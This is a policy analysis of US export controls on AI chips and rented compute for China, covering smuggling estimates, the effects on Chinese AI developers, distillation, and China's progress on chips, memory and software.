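In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia privately that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the published limits had not changed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July it said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these Chinese sales. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

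The ban on selling the H20 to China is hard to explain as a security measure, because it lasted three months and ended with a payment. If the chip was too dangerous to sell in April, a 15 per cent fee did not make it safer in August. The reversal also gave Chinese companies a good reason not to depend on whatever chip the US government allowed next.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The US government's share of the revenue would rise to 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collected the money through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where the tariff is charged. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*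 notes that the easier licensing policy appears to depend on the chips passing through the United States.

The January 2026 rule made BIS's case-by-case review available for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second, so BIS had finally added the measure it missed with the H20. The main conditions were:

- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they left;
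- China could receive no more than half as much of a product's computing power as American customers had;
- the exporter had to certify that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers;
- the buyer had to screen its own customers and show that it had adequate security.

These conditions are a serious attempt at a graduated restriction. They limit the type of chip, the quantity and the customer, and the laboratory test can confirm which chips are in a shipment. They do much less to control what happens to the chips after delivery.

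The volumes are uncertain. If an H200 costs $25,000, the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October would be about 96,000 chips, and the 25 per cent tariff on them would raise up to $600 million. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would cost $15 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have sold many of those in earlier quarters, or the estimate may be too high. In any case, US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the US government had already let those chips through and only the Chinese government was holding them back.

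*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that when Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had halted these shipments, it also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. So for the H20 and then the H200, shipments were much smaller than the US government allowed.

The limits on buying and renting are also inconsistent. Washington was willing to license tens of thousands of H200s for a single Chinese company, but if that company rents 758 of the same chips in Malaysia, the data centre now needs a licence too. BIS would be choosing the riskier arrangement if it approved the purchase but refused the rental, because a rental is easier to inspect and cut off. It can avoid this by using its case-by-case review to approve rentals of any chip the same customer could buy.

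### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

After the May 2025 reversal, the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the government might replace the worldwide system with controls on places where smuggling was common, particularly in Southeast Asia. BIS introduced such controls in the rule that also limits rented computing power. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

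There is no national cap. Under the exclusion for companies with a US parent, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment. A Malaysian, Japanese or German company building there needs a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have let trusted companies from allied countries qualify as well. BIS can punish an American parent more easily, which is a fair reason to trust it more, but the same could be said of many Japanese companies with large American businesses. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, whose governments the US government is asking for help.

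Those governments have been cooperative so far. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at data centres (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the city to break other countries' laws. Indonesia was asking its industry about the effects on investment. Malaysia had gone further. It began requiring permits to export American AI chips in July 2025, and in November 2026 its customs officers were checking whether companies had sent chips on to other countries.

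The cooperation may partly reflect fear of the penalties BIS has threatened for countries that tolerate evasion. Penalties can make a government act, but they also give it a reason not to report what it finds. The Diffusion Rule at least offered governments a larger cap in return for better controls. A similar offer to the five countries, such as removal from the list after two years of good inspections, would reward them for finding smuggled chips.

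The timing also affects how seriously other governments take the list. BIS issued the rule as Trump left for a meeting with Xi, and after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down. Some governments may suspect that Washington would trade the rule away in talks with Beijing. Smugglers can also move to countries that are not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, but smugglers will usually move first because they need only a new front company and a warehouse.

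### How many chips reach China illegally?

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In the best-known estimate, published in 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether controls are working. Smuggling at the low end would hardly affect the leading Chinese developers, while at the high end it would supply several clusters of the size that American laboratories used in 2024.

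Other figures suggest the low end is too optimistic. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. Ang reports an allegation that Megaspeed alone channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. At $40,000 each, that would be nearly 190,000 chips, more than the think tank's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the allegation does not cover the same period as the estimate.

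Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China and other places. The timing was embarrassing, but the case also illustrates an argument for legal sales. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 with a licence has less reason to pay a smuggler for one, though it still has a strong reason to smuggle a B200.

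Indonesia's investigation of Megaspeed shows how officials now find missing chips. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found unused server racks without their processors, which suggested that nobody had installed the chips there. Inspections like this are convincing, but they come long after the shipment, and BIS has very few people to do them. When the think tank studied the problem, a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

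### Checking where a chip is

Officials could use a location check to learn which building to inspect. The most practical method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay is used to calculate the farthest it could be from the server.

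Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip appear further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The location check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, and a slow network can make an honest customer look suspicious. The check also can't show who is using the chip, so it would help against smuggling but not against illegal renting.

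In May 2025 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to make such checks compulsory. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and it required exporters to report chips that had been moved or tampered with. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore the idea. In December Nvidia said it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, but installation would be optional for customers, and smugglers would not install it.

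Nvidia opposes compulsory "kill switches", which would disable a chip remotely, because hackers might use them too. That is a good objection to kill switches but a weaker one to location checks, which only have to report a distance. The harder problem is that foreign customers may distrust any chip that reports to an American server. Beijing raised this worry about the H20 in July 2025.

BIS can try the method without waiting for Congress. The November rule relies on due diligence and reporting, but BIS can also attach conditions to individual licences. It could offer large data centres in the five countries faster approval if they install Nvidia's software. A few hundred sites would be enough to learn how often the checks fail. Chips already smuggled into China would remain hard to find, because nobody there would install the software.

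### Keeping the line up to date

Even a limit that officials can measure and check will shift relative to the best chips as they improve. In early 2024, the best new Nvidia data-centre chip that China could buy without a licence, the H20, had 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. In January 2026, the best chip that BIS would consider licensing, the H200, had 44 per cent of the B200's. The US government had loosened the limit considerably relative to the best chip on sale, but it did so through a private letter, two revenue deals and a presidential announcement, and never published a principle for where to set the limit.

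If BIS leaves the limit at 21,000 TPP, the permitted chips will fall further behind with each new generation, until Chinese companies have no reason to buy them and the limit becomes a ban that nobody decided on. If BIS raises the limit whenever Nvidia has older stock to sell, China's computing power will grow with America's. BIS could instead set the limit as a percentage of the TPP and memory speed of the best chip on general sale, and recalculate it every year. Nvidia could still design a chip just below the limit, but it would know the limit in advance, and the gap would stay about as large as the government intended.

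Customer lists need the same attention. BIS added 143 organisations to the Entity List in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). A company can set up a new shell in days, so a list with no additions for six months mostly stops companies that keep using their own names.

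## How much do Chinese AI firms lose when access is cut?

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). The harm to Chinese developers depends on how much computing power they got from such suppliers and how easily they can replace it. Available estimates suggest Chinese firms rented about a quarter of their AI compute abroad in 2026. Losing it would mainly delay new large models, because companies such as Tencent can already run finished models on chips in China. Ordinary businesses cut off from American models would probably lose least, since cheap Chinese models can do much of the same work.

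### Where China's computing power comes from

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimated how much AI compute China can use, counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), IFP put the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. IFP expected the rented part to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, about a third of the total by the end of 2027.

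IFP put the rented share for 2026 at 24 per cent and the share from smuggled chips at 22 per cent (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). IFP based its forecast on trends before the November rule, so the 2027 figures describe what Chinese firms stood to lose.

Both shares are uncertain because neither smugglers nor cloud companies publish the numbers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes the rented amount as unknown. IFP's figure for the smuggled share is equivalent to about a million H100s, seven times the Center for a New American Security's middle estimate for 2024. Part of the gap arises because IFP's figure covers several years of smuggling and one newer B200 counts as more than two H100s, but the difference is still large.

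The rented share is sensitive to errors in IFP's rental forecast. If Chinese firms would have rented half as much compute in 2027 as IFP expected, the share would be 19 per cent. If they would have rented 50 per cent more than expected, it would be 41 per cent. One way to narrow this range is to estimate China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips China obtains through every channel, and a companion article works backwards from the compute Chinese models need for training and use.

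If Chinese firms lost all their rented compute, their total compute would still grow, but much more slowly, while American companies kept building. Without rentals, IFP's forecast for 2027 falls to 6 million H100s, 30 per cent more than Chinese firms had in 2026 with rentals included.

Rhodium Group compared two possible American policies for 2027. If Chinese firms can keep renting chips, but only through the big American cloud companies, the United States has up to seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms can use. If Washington strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio rises to twelve. Assuming the American total is the same in both cases, the second policy leaves Chinese firms with about 40 per cent less compute than the first. That is close to the 46 per cent that IFP attributes to rented and smuggled chips together, although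 smuggled chips already in China would keep running.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2026 | All compute available to Chinese firms | 4.6 million H100s, 24 per cent of it rented |
| IFP, 2027, on trends before the November rule | All compute available to Chinese firms | 8.8 million H100s, about 32 per cent of it rented |
| Rhodium Group, 2027 | US compute compared with all compute available to Chinese firms | 7 to 1 with managed renting, 12 to 1 with strict enforcement |
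| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026 | Compute that China owns, compared with the United States | Less than 5 per cent |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If Chinese firms owned compute equal to a twentieth of the American total but could use the equivalent of a seventh, they would be renting about two-thirds of their compute, twice the share IFP gives for 2027. The ownership figure may leave out smuggled chips, which would explain part of the difference. These estimates are good enough to show that renting is a major source of compute, but not to predict within a few per cent how much Chinese firms would lose if access were cut.

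The unlicensed allowance in the November rule can't replace much of the lost access. If the limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, Chinese firms would need about 3,700 unconnected data centres, each supplying 757 H100s, to reach the 2.8 million that IFP expected them to rent.

### Training and serving

Developers want their best chips in one place for training, but inference, which means running the finished model for users, can use smaller sites and slower chips. Many Chinese firms therefore train models abroad and run inference in China, a compromise that people in the data-centre business described to the Chinese magazine Caijing (Wallstreetcn, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*).

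An analysis on ChinaTalk argued that connection delays probably prevent Chinese developers from training at scale on chips rented in overseas data centres. A reader replied that distance should not be a barrier, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader has the better case, because the heavy traffic in training runs between chips in the same building, and engineers in China can wait a fraction of a second longer for progress reports.

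In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had used a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Information later reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive for K3, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Tencent also distinguished between training and serving models when it reported its results on 18 November. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no impact on the cloud business, which mainly serves finished models and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips to do so. But its president, Martin Lau, admitted that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would now take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

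Serving a popular model still takes a lot of chips. After releasing K3, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and paused new subscriptions while it added more (Creative Strategies, *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*). In November, DeepSeek began cutting off free users' long conversations and capping their daily use (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The rule can't have caused Moonshot's shortage, which came months earlier, and it may have had little to do with DeepSeek's. But it could make such shortages worse, because a developer that loses a training cluster in Malaysia may have to train on chips that now serve its users.

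A Chinese model can reach users outside China without its developer renting any compute. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. If a French company downloads the weights of Moonshot's Kimi and runs them on its own Nvidia chips for French customers, no one is supplying compute to a Chinese firm, so the November rule does not apply. Moonshot would keep those users, though it might earn little from them.

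### What changed in November 2026

Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", no matter when a company had started leasing or building abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). But Lau also predicted that China's own supply chain would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres around the world. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected it to affect next year's products and services and suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent, Ganglani reported. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue had just grown by 53 per cent, to $9.1 billion in the quarter. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the slower growth from that base would cost Alibaba between $3 billion and $8 billion. The rule might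 not explain all of that loss, since fast-growing businesses often slow down anyway. Wu expected growth to recover to at least 50 per cent by 2028.

Wu thought it was too early to judge the effect on Alibaba's Qwen models, but said the company's own chips could already fully support training very large models. Alibaba has a reason to praise the chips, since it plans to list its chip division on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its warning to investors about 2027 suggests that it may not yet have enough of them.

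Some suppliers went further than the rule required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, the Financial Times reported, although exporters can still apply for licences to ship there. DAMAC, a United Arab Emirates company that had reportedly provided Nvidia computing infrastructure to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to 정. Chinese firms may therefore lose capacity that BIS would have let them keep.

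Moonshot seems the most exposed of the Chinese developers. It rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, according to a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters investigation (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). The Information reported that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 8,600 H100s for a year, more than eleven times the number Moonshot can rent there without a licence.

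Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it lost all its overseas compute, the interval could grow to a year or more, which would delay K4 until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been renting more compute in Europe and plans to talk to Chinese chipmakers, but 陳's sources say that domestic compute cannot make up for the loss. The November rule also covers data centres in Europe, so Moonshot would need licences to rent large amounts of compute there too.

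Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date. One person told Reuters that the new compute limits could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the limits took effect only on 19 November, and existing services have until February to get licences, so the limits can hardly explain why Z.ai was already late. Another explanation in the Reuters report, that American safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, fits the timing better. On 23 November Z.ai released a stopgap, GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

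Z.ai may suffer less than Moonshot from the compute limits. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

The accounts of delays at Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed insiders, as Cornelißen points out, and neither company responded to Reuters. A company that is late with a model may also have a motive to blame Washington. Tencent's and Alibaba's public statements are better evidence because named executives made them to investors, but they are still forecasts. By early December, no Chinese developer had published figures for how much compute it had lost.

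### How much does distillation add?

DeepSeek's researchers have made the most direct estimate of what distillation is worth. In October 2026 they calculated internally that losing access to distillation completely could put them nine months behind the best American models, instead of three to six, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Distillation would therefore save DeepSeek three to six months. Unlike outsiders, the researchers know how DeepSeek trains its models, but the article does not explain their method, and the estimate is a forecast for one company.

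DeepSeek's January 2025 technical report on R1 compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition after training on R1's answers, but only 47.0 per cent after reinforcement learning, in which it tried problems and was rewarded for correct answers. This result does not directly show what a leading Chinese laboratory gains from Claude or GPT, because R1 was DeepSeek's own model and much larger than the model trained on its answers.

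The same report also describes R1-Zero, a large model that DeepSeek trained without a teacher model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. R1-Zero may still have had some indirect help from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later acknowledged in *Nature* that web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by those models, though it denied adding such data deliberately.

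An older paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), gives more support to the view that distillation matters little. Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its style and had improved little or not at all on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. The experiment predates reasoning models, whose written steps teach a student model much more than short chat answers do, so it probably understates what a laboratory can gain from distillation today.

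Anthropic's 2026 experiment with Claude's reasoning traces is more recent, but it measured only what the full reasoning adds to a summary, not the total gain from distillation.

In July, Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and attributed it to the company's own improvements to the model's architecture. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese companies focus on efficient models partly because they are short of compute and capital, which makes it plausible that they have made real advances of their own. But Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, which suggests that copying still helps.

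Distillation also saves compute. A developer that can't copy a stronger model's reasoning has to let its own model try many more problems, which takes a lot of chip time. Losing both distillation and rented chips could therefore set a developer back further than the separate estimates suggest. DeepSeek's nine months covers only the loss of distillation, and Moonshot's one-year interval covers only the loss of overseas compute.

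### What a small gap can and can't show

In early December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, based on benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. IFP's study estimated the general gap between Chinese and American models at about six and a half months.

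These figures come from different tests and dates, so they do not show that the gap shrank from October to December. The gap also looks smallest just after a Chinese release. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind on the day it releases a model. If it releases nothing better for six months while American developers keep improving, it can end up nine months behind, and after a year it could be fifteen months behind.

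People who think the controls have failed can point to IFP's own figures, reported by ServerNews, which give the United States about sixteen times China's training compute but a lead of only half a year. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published by a congressional commission on China, finds that sharing models openly helps Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. On this view, a laboratory with skilled engineers can do without most of the chips that the United States withholds.

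The same numbers also fit the view that the controls work but leak. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls compute the most important ingredient in AI development. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. On this view the gap would be much wider if Chinese laboratories had only the chips and data that American policy allows them. Anthropic sells competing models and wants stricter controls, but its explanation is consistent with what insiders say about Moonshot and Z.ai.

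Both views predict a small gap between US and Chinese models as long as Chinese laboratories can get around restrictions on chips and distillation, so a small gap doesn't show which view is right. The predictions differ once those routes are closed. If Chinese laboratories keep up mainly because of chips and distillation, those that lose access to them should fall further behind within a release or two. If engineering matters more, they should stay about where they are.

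Moonshot's release after K4 will be a better test of the controls than K4 itself. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release K4 in about January 2027, shortly before existing overseas services need licences. An on-time K4 would be weak evidence, because Moonshot could have trained it mostly before the deadline. If Moonshot still released models every six months and stayed three months behind after a real loss of compute, the controls would look ineffective. They would look effective if its gap doubled while laboratories with their own chips kept up.

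The test works only if someone checks that Moonshot's compute fell. If Moonshot moved its rentals to Europe or hid them behind a company in Singapore, that would show that firms can still get around the limits, but not how well Moonshot would do without the chips. BIS's licence records and large data centres' bills would therefore be as useful as benchmark scores.

The gap could also widen because American closed models start to improve faster, even if Chinese laboratories lose nothing. American open-weight models are a useful comparison because their developers face no such limits on chips. By Raschka's calculation, the best of them in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far as Kimi. If Kimi and Ergo both fell another three months behind in 2027, the likely cause would be faster progress in the closed models. If only Kimi did, the controls would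 be a better explanation. That Ergo was further behind than Kimi in December also suggests that access to chips is not the only thing that determines how close a developer is to the frontier.

### What ordinary businesses use instead

A Chinese retailer or bank that loses access to American models can usually switch to a domestic one. When OpenAI announced its block in June 2024, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu quickly offered OpenAI's users free tokens and help switching. Chinese firms have many more domestic options now. Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in November 2026, and the office version of ByteDance's Doubao had 8 million, according to Caixin.

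A business that switches to Chinese models may even pay less. Luong finds that most Chinese laboratories charge far less than their foreign competitors for their best products. They also publish their models' weights, so a business can run a model on its own machines. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, so a company is more likely to find one adapted to its industry.

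There is little direct evidence on how much firms lose when they switch models. A company has to rewrite its instructions for the new model, test the answers again and sometimes retrain staff. For an online shop that translates product descriptions, this is probably a few weeks of work, and a model three months behind the best will do the job just as well. A software company whose programmers rely on Claude for long, difficult tasks has more to lose, because an AI agent running on a slightly weaker model can fail to finish a task and leave someone to repair the work.

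ByteDance's purchases suggest that some buyers see a difference between US and Chinese models. The company has its own models but spends heavily on OpenAI's through Microsoft. Many Chinese users also accept considerable trouble and risk to reach Claude through resellers, even though Chinese developers claim their models match it. But large technology companies and determined programmers are not typical customers, so their choices are weak evidence of how much a business such as a supermarket chain would value the difference.

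Ordinary Chinese businesses could be affected more by limits on compute than by losing American models. Alibaba's AI cloud revenue comes largely from China, and there is still a lot of "untapped demand" among Chinese companies, a Beijing-based consultant told ABC News. If Alibaba has fewer chips next year, it will have to choose between training Qwen and serving those customers. Businesses that have never used an American model could then pay more for a Chinese one or wait longer for its answers.

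## Do restrictions speed up China's effort to build its own AI stack?

American restrictions have given Chinese chipmakers more customers than they can supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of them, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but these will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The part in shortest supply is fast memory, which a separate US control keeps scarce. New limits on rented chips or on models will therefore add little to Chinese chip production over the next year or two. They will probably do more for Chinese programming software, which doesn't need a factory and improves as more developers use it.

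### Chip design

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The next Ascend, the 960, will be available in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese summary of brokers' research, gives the 960DT version a speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second, so Huawei would match the H100 about five years after its release. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip of 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's on paper.

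Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Nvidia links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's newest system links 8,192, but data moves more slowly between distant chips, so programmers have to keep most of the traffic between neighbours. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, announced the Zhenwu V900 in September. The chip has 216 gigabytes of memory and three times the performance of its predecessor, the M890, and sales should begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Zhao, 2026, *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*). Alibaba calls it the most powerful AI chip in China, but outsiders can't check the claim because the company has not published even a theoretical figure for its speed (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*). Another chip designer, Cambricon, is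 aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported.

Chinese designers now lead their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who think Chinese chips will displace nearly all foreign ones. Huawei's Eric Xu says the Ascend line already outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Market share is a poor measure of progress, though, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia stops selling, even if Huawei doesn't make more chips.

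### Fabrication

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes chips for both Huawei and Cambricon. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China, so SMIC uses an older kind of machine and prints the same layer several times. It fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre, while TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly two-to-one lead until 2030.

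Repeated printing is slow. SMIC needs around eight months to turn a blank silicon disc, or wafer, into finished Ascend processors, according to a JP Morgan estimate that Tom's Hardware reported in May. TSMC needs about three months for similar work.

SMIC also produces more defective chips, and large chips suffer most because the share that work falls exponentially with area. In an illustration from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect density, about 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2025 chip would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose the smaller size for this reason.

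Even so, SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei in 2023, despite controls that were supposed to stop China at 14 to 16 nanometres, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's Ascend line would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, according to SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in 2025 that Huawei was also building three factories of its own. Fabrication therefore limits how good each Chinese chip is, but it is no longer the main limit on how many chips China can make.

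### Memory, the layer that limits the rest

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it can read a model's weights quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply it to Nvidia. Washington restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates that much of Huawei's production this year still depends on foreign memory.

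| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C, the 2025 model | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Fewer than a third of the 750,000 chips with HBM use Chinese HBM. This split is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its own smuggling figure highly speculative. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its yearly output of computing power could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

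China's largest memory maker, CXMT, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025 and may devote 100,000 a month by 2028. It has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, which assumes far more Chinese memory than forecasters expect, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

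Huawei says it has developed its own HBM. In February 2027 it will present a design with twice as many data connections as the current standard, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). But Huawei has not disclosed who manufactures its memory, and a conference paper doesn't show that anyone can mass-produce the design.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) cites a report that points the other way. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. US rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China, and both say they comply. The report relies on unnamed dealers and gives no volumes, so it is weak evidence of how much foreign memory Huawei uses, though it fits the shortage that other sources describe.

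A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one unit of HBM3E in China at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei's 950DT card needs four stacks, which would cost $16,000 at that price, more than two-fifths of what Huawei now charges for the whole card.

### Software, training and serving

Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, to be years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

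But training on Ascend chips is possible. In May 2025 Huawei researchers reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of them. These researchers knew the hardware better than any customer could, so the two cases together suggest that the chips can train large models but are hard for outsiders to use. Huawei is trying to make them easier to use. The 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, and the company has published much of CANN's code and connected CANN to PyTorch, the American open-source software that most AI developers already know.

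Chinese chips are further along in running finished models than in training new ones. Zhao reports that Alibaba's M890 systems have run Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference. According to the brokers' research on CFi.CN, several developers think the 950DT can also train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters, but DeepSeek's plan suggests that at least one major buyer expects to use it first for inference, which is easier.

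CUDA got better partly because leading laboratories kept reporting its faults to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories could do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, if enough of them had to use it. China lacks some of the machines and memory needed to make chips, but improving software mostly takes engineers and demanding users, and restrictions on American chips supply those users by pushing Chinese laboratories to use CANN.

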